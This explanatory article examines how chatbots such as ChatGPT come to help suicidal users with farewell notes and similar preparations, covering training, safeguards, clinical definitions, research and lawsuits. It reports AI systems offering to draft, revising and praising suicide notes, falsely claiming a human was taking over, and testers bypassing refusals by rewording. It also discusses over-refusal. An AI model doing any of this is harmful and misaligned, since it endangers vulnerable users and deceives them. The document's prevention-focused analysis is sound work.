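# Chatbot help with practical preparation for suicide, such as farewell notes

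## How chatbots are trained to answer suicidal users

Anyone thinking of suicide can call or text 988 in the United States. The online directory Find a Helpline lists crisis services in other countries.

Some people tell chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that they want to die. Their developers train them to respond with sympathy, give the number of a crisis line and withhold any instructions for suicide. The training has worked less well on requests that concern dying but don't ask for a method.

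A user might tell a chatbot that they want to die and receive a kind reply that includes a crisis line. If, an hour later, after talking about other things, the user asks for help with a letter to their family, the chatbot might repeat the crisis number and then write the letter. A reply that offers support and also does the task is a mixed response. Writing the letter is instrumental assistance, meaning practical help with a task that serves a user's preparation for suicide, without urging suicide or explaining how to do it. Such replies still occur. Axios' *Study* (2026) reported that most of the models in a large test by Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, were too willing to help with farewell notes and similar tasks.

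The crisis number and the letter have different origins, which become visible once one follows how a company makes a chatbot.

### From predicting text to answering people

A chatbot generates text using a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of setting these parameters. The training software gives the model a stretch of text from the web, books or other sources, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The software then calculates a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually followed. The penalty is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The software adjusts each parameter slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this process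 over trillions of tokens.

The result is a program that continues text. It has no settled habit of answering questions or declining to answer them. Given the first lines of a letter, it produces a plausible continuation, and it can do so in an intimate and convincing voice because its training text includes letters of every sort, novels and advice columns. The model therefore has the skill to write the letter to the family before anybody has trained it on how to treat a suicidal user.

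The second stage, fine-tuning, uses far less text, chosen far more carefully. People write or select example conversations in which an assistant answers the way the company wants, and the model is trained to predict that text as it was in the first stage. It learns the format of a dialogue, a tone, and habits such as doing what the user asks. Good examples of how to answer someone in crisis require specialists. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners supported the company's research for one update of ChatGPT, some of them by writing ideal replies to prompts about mental health. OpenAI also teaches and checks the model using what it calls taxonomies, which are detailed guides to the features of sensitive conversations and to the replies the company does and does not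 want.

Example replies cannot cover every conversation, so a third stage, reinforcement learning, uses ratings. In its common form, the model writes several replies to the same message and people mark which they prefer. The company uses many such comparisons to train a separate reward model, which gives higher scores to the kinds of replies people preferred. The software then adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote in December 2025 that for conversations about suicide and self-harm it combines preferences from real people with data it generates from its own ideas of Claude's character. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), its safety staff can work with the training teams to update the reward model when tests find harmful replies.

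This stage can only be as good as the ratings. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, note that reward models trained on human feedback favour agreeable replies, and an agreeable reply to someone in despair may affirm the despair. Clinicians are better judges of these replies than the general public, but they also disagree with each other. When clinicians scored ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable in only 71 to 77% of cases. If the ratings used in training vary as much, the model gets inconsistent guidance for the conversations where it most needs clear guidance.

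### Where a chatbot learns to refuse

A refusal is a reply that declines to do what the user asked, even if it offers something else. The language model becomes likely to refuse because its fine-tuning examples included refusals in similar contexts and the reward model scored them well there. No written rule inside the model produces them. A company can strengthen this tendency through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude includes guidance on sensitive conversations.

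A chatbot's response therefore depends a good deal on which requests the training examples cover. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to give no self-harm instructions and to shift to supportive language instead. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) similarly states that ChatGPT declines to provide instructions for suicide or self-harm and offers local crisis resources. This rule suits explicit requests, whose wording alone shows the danger, such as a question about how to die by suicide. But a farewell letter to one's family contains no instructions, so a model could write one without breaking the rule.

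OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to consider earlier signs of distress when it reads an ordinary-looking request. If those signs change the request's meaning, ChatGPT is meant to refuse it and guide the user toward support. Safe responses improved by 50% in internal tests on long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate, so the gain is hard to interpret.

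OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, a chatbot correctly points to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, gives an answer that goes against the safeguards. The imagined evening with the letter follows the same pattern.

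Training a model to refuse more often leads to a different error, over-refusal, in which it declines requests that are harmless or would have helped the user. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by staff of the American helpline Crisis Text Line, cites earlier research in which many chatbots would not answer plain factual questions about suicide. Developers test for both errors. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that carried a clear risk and refused 0.075% of harmless ones. Anthropic also tested messages in which the user's intent is unclear, which would probably include a bare request for a letter to one's family, but gave no separate score for them.

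OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a method it calls safe completions, a compromise between answering and refusing. The model is trained to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, for instance by giving a partial or general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail. This works well when a question has such a detail, but it is far from obvious what the model should leave out of a farewell letter.

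### Safeguards outside the model

In addition to the model, companies use a safeguard classifier, a separate program that scans conversations for signs of risk. It outputs only a label or a score, which other software acts on.

On Claude.ai, the classifier is a small AI model that looks for possible suicidal ideation and for fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm. Anthropic's published protocol also lists users who want advice on helping someone else. When the classifier detects any of these, a banner shows helplines for the user's region, which Anthropic gets from the crisis-support provider ThroughLine. The banner doesn't change the model's reply, so a crisis number and a farewell letter on the same screen may come from different programs, although a model can also write both.

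Other safeguards can change or block the reply itself. Anthropic can use a classifier to add instructions to the system prompt during a conversation; the company's example is a user who seems to want spam or malware. In a narrow set of cases, it can also stop the answer altogether. OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that go against the model's safety training. According to OpenAI (2025), these assess text, images and audio in real time. The company said in August 2025 that some replies it should have blocked got through, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious they were. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI also began to route some conversations that show signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The company says these models apply its safety guidelines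 more consistently.

A classifier processes only the text it receives, and a user may mention wanting to die in one chat and ask for a farewell note in a new one. To address this, OpenAI introduced safety summaries in May 2026. A specially trained model writes short factual notes on earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT can draw on them in later conversations for a limited time. That month OpenAI also began letting adults nominate a trusted contact. If the automated system flags a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person, and trained staff review the situation. If they share the concern, the contact gets a brief message that includes none of the chat. OpenAI aims to complete these reviews in under an hour.

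According to a February 2026 comparison by Saltz and Leibowicz, when a message indicates a high probability of self-harm or suicide, Google's Gemini directs the user to crisis resources and does not continue the conversation. Meta offers outside developers a classifier, Llama Guard, that includes a category for suicide and self-harm, and lets them decide whether to turn such protections on.

All classifiers have trouble with rare events, a problem OpenAI compares to screening for a rare disease. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, testing a million people will find 99 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flag 9,999 who are well. A company can reduce false alarms by raising the classifier's threshold, but it will then miss more real cases. False alarms do little harm when they trigger a banner, but more when they block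 a reply or send a message to a relative.

### Ideation, plan, intent, preparation, attempt

People use the word "suicidal" for several different states that clinicians distinguish. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan or an intention to act. Passive ideation is a wish to be dead without active intent. A plan is an idea, rough or detailed, of how one would end one's life. Intent means intending to act on the thoughts, and a person can have it without a plan. A preparatory act is something a person does to get ready for a suicide attempt or for being dead, such as writing a note or giving away possessions. An attempt is an act of self-harm by which the person means, at least in part, to die. Clinicians call self-harm without any wish to die non-suicidal self-injury, which people may use to relieve acute emotional pain.

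Many clinicians place patients among these states using the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard instrument that gives different services common terms for severity. In Saltz and Leibowicz's spectrum, preparatory behaviour comes directly before an attempt. A user who has talked of wanting to die and then asks for a farewell letter appears to be further along this spectrum than one who has only talked.

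People don't move through this order on a fixed schedule, though. They move toward crisis and back toward stability, sometimes within a single conversation, and even experts are bad at predicting who will act. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four in every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. The strongest predictor is past behaviour, especially earlier attempts and self-injury, and most chatbots have no access to that history.

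### How many users are at risk

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of active ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". This figure excludes users who express only suicidal ideation or give only hints. OpenAI also estimated that around 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The second percentage covers more kinds of content but is lower only because it counts messages instead of users, and most users send many messages about other things.

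OpenAI called this an initial analysis and warned that the estimates could change materially. The true share could be higher or lower than the published 0.15%. Because the share is so small, even a few false positives could inflate it. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would by itself produce a share of 0.10%, two thirds of the published figure, and OpenAI gave no error rate for its detector. The count also leaves out people who never say openly what they intend. Zuromski and colleagues describe indirect and gradual disclosure as typical of adolescents, and found almost no research on how well publicly used chatbots detect risk as a conversation unfolds.

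OpenAI appears to have published no newer estimate. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million but did not give the share at risk. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (August 2026) still multiplied the October percentage by 900 million, which gives over 1.35 million people a week. This estimate combines a rate from one date with a user count from another, and it cannot be added up over a year because the same person may appear in many weeks. Even if two thirds of the flags were false, some 450,000 people a week would remain. OpenAI did not break the figure down by what these users asked for, so it does not show how many wanted help with a letter.

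## Which requests count as practical help with preparing for suicide

Counting the users who want help with a farewell letter requires first deciding which letters to count. A woman about to have heart surgery and a woman who has told the chatbot she wants to die may type the same request and get identical replies, but only the reply to the suicidal woman is instrumental assistance, meaning practical help with preparing for suicide.

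### Three conditions

A reply is instrumental assistance when it meets all of these conditions:

1. Risk: the user has given signs of suicidal risk in text that the chatbot received.
2. Purpose: the task would help the user get ready for a suicide attempt or for being dead.
3. Help: the chatbot does the task, wholly or in part.

A stated wish to be dead is enough to meet the risk condition. The FDA's *Suicidal Ideation and Behavior* (2012), draft guidance from the US drug regulator that follows the Columbia scale, puts such a wish at the lowest of five levels of ideation. A plan, an intention to act or an earlier attempt is a stronger sign. The request itself can be the sign, as when someone asks for what they call a suicide note. Otherwise the sign has to come from elsewhere in the conversation. Hints are harder to classify. Axios wrote that models in the Transluce test helped even when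 the user's distress "should have been apparent", but careful readers could disagree about when distress becomes apparent.

A request's purpose depends on what the user means to do with the result, which a chatbot can't observe. In a test with a simulated user, the tester sets the purpose in the simulated user's instructions. In a real conversation, an evaluator has to infer it from what the user wrote before and after the request.

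The help condition covers a finished letter, an outline, a checklist or a polished version of the user's own draft. Adding a crisis line doesn't change the classification. apgard ai's *Introducing the apgard Benchmark for Youth Mental Wellbeing*, which presents a test of how chatbots treat young users, likewise says that mentioning support is not enough if the reply reinforces the harmful objective. The condition doesn't cover drafting a message that tells the user's sister how bad things are and asks her to come over.

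### How it differs from other replies to suicidal users

A chatbot encourages suicide when it urges the user on or approves of the decision. It can give practical help without approving, as mixed responses show. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers used a language model to sort 391,562 messages by 28 codes and checked a sample by hand. They validated 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbots frequently acknowledged the user's feelings, and in a small number of cases they encouraged self-harm. A chatbot can write a farewell letter on request without doing either, so counts of these two behaviors could both miss it. Because all the participants had reported harm, their logs can't show how common any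 of these replies is among ordinary users.

Information about methods makes a user more able to carry out an attempt, but help with a farewell letter or a plan for the dog's care does not, so explaining the harm in practical help requires a separate argument.

Romanticising death means presenting it as peace, escape or reunion. The apgard ai account of failures with suicidal children lists it alongside goodbye messages and help with preparation. A chatbot can romanticise death and help with preparation in the same text, for example by drafting a farewell letter filled with images of rest. An evaluator should then record two failures, because the letter would still be a failure without the images.

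Fiction and role-play about the user's own death are harder to separate from practical help. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that a friend had shown her suicide fiction Claude had been writing for the friend. In it, Claude predicted how Schwettmann might react. A story like that may be bad for the user, but it usually doesn't meet the purpose condition because it doesn't settle any affairs for the people they would leave behind. If the story contains a letter addressed to the user's actual family, though, the user now has a farewell note, even if the rest is fiction.

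Emotional support can also involve writing. A user who can't say what is wrong may find the words with help, and writing about despair to keep or to show a doctor is not preparation for suicide. A farewell note may contain most of the same sentences, but it is meant for people to read after the writer's death.

### The tasks, and what the Columbia scale counts

Users may ask for help writing farewell notes to family or friends, or putting their affairs in order with a will, a list of accounts or instructions about their belongings. Some may ask for help arranging care for a child, an elderly parent or a pet. Others may ask for messages timed to arrive after their death, perhaps on a birthday.

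These tasks overlap. *Understanding for Prevention*, an analysis of suicide notes and forensic reports, found that 39% of the notes were wholly or partly farewells and 27% explained the reason for the suicide. Another 16% gave instructions, distributed possessions or made other requests. A chatbot that agrees to write a note may therefore also help the person distribute their possessions.

The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale has a category for preparatory acts. Its long interview form, County of Monterey's *Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) Full Lifetime & Recent*, describes these as steps "towards imminently making a suicide attempt", which can include "anything beyond a verbalization or thought". The form distinguishes getting hold of a means of suicide from "preparing for one's death by suicide", and gives giving things away and writing a suicide note as examples of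 the second. The short screening form, New York State Psychiatric Institute's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2021), adds writing a will. Neither form mentions pets, dependants or scheduled messages, but their lists are only examples, and finding a home for a dog because one intends to die is plainly preparation for suicide.

The word "imminently" causes more trouble. Read strictly, it would exclude someone who writes the letters now and intends to die next year. But the interviewer's question to the patient omits the word, as does the definition that the Indian Health Service, a US government health agency, uses for its own reporting. The FDA keeps "imminent" in the category's name. Instrumental assistance, as defined above, has no such time limit. A chatbot seldom knows when a user intends to act, and a note written months earlier is just as usable when they do.

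A preparatory act must also go "beyond a verbalization". Asking a chatbot for a note is only a verbalization, but once the chatbot supplies the text, the user has a note. The reply therefore helps turn a statement into a preparatory act. The screening form is broader because it also asks whether the person has "started to do anything" to end their life. A clinician using it might reasonably record the request even if the chatbot refused.

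Some instruments, such as the Suicide Intent Scale, have separate items for final arrangements and for a suicide note. *Suicide or accident?*, a study of deaths among people under 16, used this scale. Of the 41 young people who died by suicide, 18 left a note and ten had made some or all of their final arrangements, so at least eight left a note without arranging anything else. A test that covered only wills and belongings would not have counted those notes.

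Clinicians treat preparatory acts as warnings. Columbia Psychiatry's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS)* describes preparation, including writing a note, as a sign of heightened risk even in someone who has never attempted suicide. The FDA classifies preparatory acts as suicidal behaviour, along with attempts, rather than as suicidal ideation.

### Hard cases

A man with a few weeks to live asks a chatbot for help with letters to his children, and it writes them. Although the letters prepare for his death, they aren't instrumental assistance, because he has given no sign of suicidal risk. If he adds that he wishes he were dead already, he would answer yes to the Columbia scale's first question, and the letters would count. Dying people can be suicidal too, though counting the letters seems harsh because a wish for a long illness to end need not involve any thought of suicide.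 The definition only identifies the conversation as one that needs care and doesn't specify what the chatbot should do next.

The risk condition also excludes a healthy person's request for a will, because a will alone is not evidence of suicide risk. The Columbia screening form lists a will only as an example of what people may mention when asked whether they have prepared to end their lives.

Whether a novelist's request counts depends on its purpose. Help with a scene in which a character leaves a suicide note isn't practical help with preparing for suicide, even if the novelist has mentioned having suicidal thoughts. The request does count if the character has the novelist's name and children and the "scene" is a letter to those children. An evaluator can often tell which kind of request it is from the text itself.

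Letters written in therapy are harder to classify. A therapist may ask a patient to write to a parent who has died, or to the part of themselves that wants to die. The patient may have shown every sign of risk, and the chatbot may well write most of the letter. Helping with such a letter isn't instrumental assistance, because the letter is part of the treatment. But the chatbot has only the user's word that the letter is for therapy. A goodbye letter to living relatives would work equally well as a farewell note, so an evaluator who has only the conversation should record its purpose as unknown.

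Some countries and US states allow doctors to help certain dying patients end their lives under a set procedure. A patient approved under it may want help writing letters to their family, and writing them is preparation for death. Whether this help counts as instrumental assistance depends on the risk condition, and ultimately on whether a lawful assisted death is a suicide. People disagree about that, and no definition of chatbot behaviour will settle it. A workable rule is to treat an approved request as no sign of suicidal risk, because the decision has already been reviewed under the procedure. Someone who mentions such laws while describing their despair has not been through that review, and their words do count as a sign of risk.

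The last case is a user who disclosed suicidal thoughts three weeks ago, has since talked about recipes and work, and now wants a letter to their brother. The disclosure is still recent by the standards of both Columbia forms. The long form covers ideation over the past month and behaviour over the past three months. The screening form groups preparatory acts by whether they happened in the last three months, three months to a year ago, or earlier.

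Suicide risk can persist for longer than two weeks. Lindh, Waern and colleagues (2018), in *Short term risk of non-fatal and fatal suicidal behaviours*, followed 804 adults whom Swedish psychiatric emergency services had assessed after self-harm. Within six months, 165 of them had attempted suicide, and ten had died by suicide. These patients were in far more danger than most people who mention suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, so the figures can't establish how long a chatbot should take an ordinary user's disclosure into account. They are still a reason not to disregard a disclosure just because two weeks have passed without further signs of risk.

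The three-week-old disclosure therefore meets the risk condition if the chatbot received it. If the user made it in another chat and nothing carried over, the condition isn't met and the letter isn't instrumental assistance, although it could do the user the same harm. This is because the definition describes what a chatbot did with the text it had. People can separately criticise a company's design decision to carry nothing from one chat to the next.

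### What research on suicide notes shows

Most people who die by suicide leave no note. *Who leaves a suicide note?* (Gotti, Turolla and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that compared people who left notes with people who didn't. In large US samples, the share who left one ranged from 18% to 31%, and in a Japanese sample of 5,161 deaths it was 30%. Smaller studies varied more widely, from 10% among adolescents in Montreal to 61% in Queensland, probably in part because some researchers counted text messages and social media posts as notes and others didn't.

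The review found no consistent profile of people who leave suicide notes. Half of the 28 studies that looked at sex reported a difference, but some found more women among the note writers and others found more men. Of the 16 studies that looked at earlier suicide attempts, three found more among people who left notes, two found fewer, and the rest found no clear difference. The findings on living alone were a little more consistent. Four of the 13 studies that looked at housing circumstances found that people who left notes were more likely to have lived alone, and none found the reverse. Most of the studies did not adjust for other differences between people who left notes and those who did not.

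Gotti and colleagues suggest that writing a note may take a degree of planning and composure that people in a chaotic or impulsive state lack. They call this a hypothesis because none of the studies measured planning, composure or organised thinking directly. They also warn clinicians not to become less vigilant when a patient hasn't written a note. The same warning applies to chatbots, because one that took precautions only when a user asked for a note could miss most of the people who go on to die by suicide.

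To learn whether writing a note makes death more likely, researchers need to compare people with suicidal thoughts who wrote one with those who didn't. Studies of people who died can't do this because they include no survivors. Huppert and colleagues studied 657 US soldiers and marines who had had suicidal thoughts. During an episode of suicidal ideation, 17% had written a note, and those who had were more likely to make an attempt in that episode. This was true of both the current episode and the worst one they remembered.

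Huppert and colleagues say that completing a note "increased the likelihood" of an attempt, which goes further than their data allow. They only observed who wrote notes. A person who is closer to acting is more likely both to write a note and to make an attempt, so the two would go together even if writing had no effect. Some notes may have been part of the attempt, written shortly before it. A treatment-seeking military sample may also differ from the general public. The study does support clinicians' habit of treating a note as a serious sign.

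Neither kind of study provides direct evidence about what a chatbot contributes. None of the comparisons that Gotti and colleagues list is between notes people wrote alone and notes they wrote with help.

### How the help could do harm

A farewell note is not itself lethal, so the argument that a chatbot does harm by writing one starts from the premise that suicidal users who ask for a note are, on average, in more danger than those who don't. Huppert's result supports this premise, which requires only an association, not causation. The association could be weaker for requests, because asking for a note is easier than writing one. Someone may request a letter on a bad night, look at it and close the chat, whereas the soldiers and marines had completed theirs. Still, it would be surprising if the association vanished.

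From here the argument can proceed in three ways, and any one of them would be enough.

Practical help may remove a reason to delay. A person may be waiting until they have explained themselves or found someone to feed the dog. Finishing that task quickly removes the reason to wait, and waiting can matter a great deal if the worst of the crisis passes in the meantime. In the Columbia interview, the interviewer asks whether anything, such as family, religion or fear of pain, has stopped the person from acting, and rates how strongly it did so.

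The evidence on such deterrents is thin. After adjusting for age, sex and earlier attempts, Lindh and colleagues found that each step towards weaker deterrents was associated with about 10% higher odds of an attempt within six months. For a patient at the group's average risk of 20.5%, one step would raise the risk to roughly 22%. Interviewers also agreed less on this item than on the other items about ideation. The full set of intensity questions, including the one on deterrents, predicted attempts only somewhat better than chance. Love of one's family is also a different sort of deterrent from an unwritten letter. People can write a short note without help in a few minutes, so a chatbot may save them very little time. The premise is more convincing for care arrangements, where the unfinished task is itself a reason to stay alive because somebody depends on the user.

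Working on the note may also rehearse the decision. To write it, or to tell a chatbot what to put in it, a person has to imagine being dead and address others as though the matter were settled. Getting a fluent letter back in seconds may make the decision look more considered than it was. But writing can just as well have the opposite effect, since someone who tries to say goodbye to a daughter may find that they can't. The research on notes doesn't show which happens more often, because a link between notes and attempts could arise either from rehearsal doing harm or from determined people writing more notes.

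These two premises also imply opposite effects when the chatbot writes more of the letter. The user composes and rehearses less, but finishes sooner. If struggling to write a goodbye sometimes stops people, a chatbot that writes it for them removes that chance to stop. Heavy help would then be bad mainly because it speeds up the preparation, and light editing mainly because the user still rehearses.

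The remaining premise is that doing the task, such as wording the letter, uses the exchange for the preparation and wastes a chance to interrupt it. The user has just revealed that they are preparing to die, and may have told nobody else. People do stop at late stages, and the Columbia scale has separate categories for attempts that someone or something else interrupted and attempts that the person stopped on their own.

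A defender of mixed responses would answer that the chatbot can interrupt and still write the letter. A flat refusal may end the conversation and leave the user alone with the task, while working on the letter together at least keeps them talking. This is the best objection to the argument, and it shows that refusing is not the same as interrupting. But it doesn't show that the finished letter adds anything to the conversation. A chatbot can keep someone talking about their daughter without writing the goodbye, and a user who came for a letter may see little reason to stay once they have it. Of the three premises, this one depends least on how writing a note affects the writer. It requires only that a better reply was available, and the research on notes doesn't test whether a better reply from a chatbot would change what the user does next.

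The evidence that Gotti and colleagues cite also gives little support to the idea that a note is a kindness to the family. Bereaved people who received a note had no better mental health than those who didn't. Those who had expected a message and got none did worse, which is a reason to take the user's wish to be understood seriously. The user can act on that wish while alive, by telling the same people the same things.

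## Deaths in which a chatbot is said to have helped with a farewell note

Evidence about chatbots and real farewell notes comes from a few deaths after which relatives read the conversations and made parts of them public. Three of these deaths, all in 2025, involved a note, and all three people had been using ChatGPT. According to the families, ChatGPT offered to draft one note, revised another and praised the third.

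### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. His father found months of ChatGPT conversations on his phone, and in August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide* (Duffy, 2025) reported that Adam had used ChatGPT for just over six months. His parents allege that during this time ChatGPT displaced his family and friends and became the one confidant who understood him.

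According to the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, Adam told ChatGPT five days before he died that he didn't want his parents to think they had done something wrong. The complaint quotes ChatGPT dismissing this worry as a reason to stay alive. The parents allege that ChatGPT then offered to write the first draft of a farewell note.

An offer to draft a note is not in itself instrumental assistance, which requires the chatbot to do at least part of the task. But in one respect an offer may be worse than drafting a note on request, because it may introduce a step the user hadn't yet decided to take. Adam's father told NBC News that his son left no note on paper but had written two inside ChatGPT. His account doesn't establish whether ChatGPT supplied any of the wording.

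The timing is also uncertain. In November 2025 the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said that ChatGPT had offered to write a note in the last hours of Adam's life, several days after the date given in the complaint. ChatGPT may have made the offer twice, or one of the two accounts may be imprecise. The public can't check this against the full log because OpenAI filed it with the court under seal. OpenAI says that the passages in the complaint are selective and need more context.

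### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, died by suicide in early 2025. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wrote about the death in a New York Times essay that August. The family had found a note that didn't sound like Sophie, and months later they learned why from her ChatGPT log. She had asked ChatGPT to improve the note so that it would hurt her parents as little as possible.

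Sophie had been talking to Harry, a persona ChatGPT played under instructions to act as a therapist and not refer her to outside help. ChatGPT suggested outside help anyway. Reiley quotes Harry urging her daughter to reach out to someone and putting professional support at the top of a list of advice. Sophie already had a therapist but told Harry she was hiding her suicidal thoughts from the therapist, so a referral to a clinician could do little for her unless it also addressed the hiding.

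This case fits the definition of instrumental assistance most clearly of the three. Sophie had told Harry that she planned to end her life, the note was for her parents to read after her death, and ChatGPT worked on its text. The case also bears on the argument that practical help can remove a reason to delay. Sophie had told Harry that she didn't want to die because of what her death would do to her family. A gentler note could have made that harm seem smaller to her and so weakened her reason not to die, but nobody can tell from the log whether it did.

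Reiley's account is a mother's reading of a private log, and no opposing party has tested it in court. But she had less reason than a plaintiff to overstate ChatGPT's role, and she wrote that Harry did not kill her daughter. She complained that the chatbot had helped Sophie hide how ill she was, and that a human therapist who heard the same things might have had to act on them.

### Zane Shamblin and Austin Gordon

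Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who had recently finished a master's degree in Texas, died by suicide in July 2025. His parents sued in Los Angeles on 6 November. According to the law firm McGuireWoods' account of the case, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the parents' central claim is that ChatGPT caused their son's mental illness and death after it was upgraded to the GPT-4o model.

Shamblin wrote his own note, and the complaint alleges that ChatGPT praised it. Praise is closer to encouragement than to practical help because it does not change the text, though the writer may take it to mean that the note is finished.

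CNN reviewed nearly 70 pages of messages from Shamblin's last night and reported that ChatGPT first gave him a crisis line after about four and a half hours. Until then, its replies had mostly gone along with him. At one point it also told him that a human was taking over the conversation, which it could not arrange.

Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, died in late 2025. His mother, Stephanie Gray, alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT rewrote a picture book he had loved as a child as a lullaby about his own death. The lullaby is closer to the replies that romanticise death than to a farewell note, because it conveyed nothing to the people he left behind. It also shows how personal such a text can become when a chatbot knows a user's history.

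### A test with a fictitious 13-year-old

Critics can object that the families chose the passages in these accounts. A test avoids this problem because the tester writes the user's messages and knows what the imaginary user intends. In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful online content, published such a test, *Fake Friend*. Its researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for invented 13-year-olds, including a girl who talked about self-harm and suicide.

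A little over an hour into her session, ChatGPT wrote farewell letters for her. The Associated Press, which reviewed the exchanges, reported that one letter was for her parents and others were for siblings and friends. ChatGPT had also often given helpful information, including a crisis line. Much as in the families' logs, it both offered support and completed the task. The researchers got past some of ChatGPT's refusals by changing how they presented their requests.

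The Center also sent 60 prompts to the underlying model repeatedly and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. This figure is weak evidence about farewell letters, since it also covers eating disorders and drug use, and the researchers had picked prompts that they expected to produce harmful replies. The letters are better evidence, because they show that in the summer of 2025 ChatGPT would write several farewell notes for a user registered as a child who had already been talking about suicide. OpenAI responded that it was still working on how ChatGPT recognises and handles sensitive situations.

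### How OpenAI answers the Raines

OpenAI filed its answer to the Raines on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT caused it. OpenAI bases the denial on the full chat history. According to the filing, Adam told ChatGPT that for several years before he first used it, he had significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts.

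If that is accurate, it weakens the claim that ChatGPT made a healthy boy suicidal more than the claim that it made a suicidal boy's situation worse. A farewell note is relevant mainly to the second claim. Safeguards for suicidal users are meant for people with this history. The filing also implies that Adam had told ChatGPT about it, so the company can hardly argue that the chatbot had no sign of risk.

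The company also says that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that Adam told ChatGPT in his last weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted, and that they had ignored him. The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages in his account for self-harm.

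These two numbers don't conflict, because a chatbot can refer someone to a crisis line a hundred times and still offer to draft a note. Neither number shows what ChatGPT wrote in the exchange about the note, which is the exchange that matters here. That August, OpenAI had said its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so they could have failed near the end despite a high total across six months.

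OpenAI also blames the way Adam used the product. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the filing's claim that his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused or contributed to the harm. The company points to its terms of use, which require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid users to seek help with suicide or bypass its safeguards. A court may accept the breach as a reason to reduce or exclude liability, but the breach explains very little about the chatbot's behaviour, because a rule against asking for such help doesn't make the model refuse it. The claim that his use was "unforeseeable" is also hard to defend, because OpenAI was already training its models to respond to people who want to harm themselves.

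### The proceeding in San Francisco

On 3 February 2026, the Superior Court of California coordinated twelve suits from four counties, including the Raine, Shamblin and Gordon suits (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). Coordination lets one judge manage cases that share questions of fact and law, which avoids repeated motions in different courts and reduces the risk of contradictory rulings. OpenAI supported the petition, while Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the cases, opposed it. The order paused all twelve suits until a coordination judge took over.

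MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee on 4 August. He warned them to work together without undue disagreement or delay. MLex lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. The appointments are organisational, and no jury has yet weighed the evidence about the notes.

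Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count four new private suits filed in San Francisco on 14 October, which the lawyers expect to join the proceeding. The attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI separately on the same day. Florida had sued in June, so courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting its products as safe when they were harmful. A state could probably win on that claim without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, which a family suing for wrongful death has to prove.

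It is unclear whether helping with a note has any legal weight of its own. California makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, lists four suits that use this statute to argue that OpenAI was negligent. One of them, Shamblin's, also alleges manslaughter. Lawyers could argue that drafting a note counts as aid. The defence could reply that a suicide does not require a note, and that a program which predicts text does nothing deliberately.

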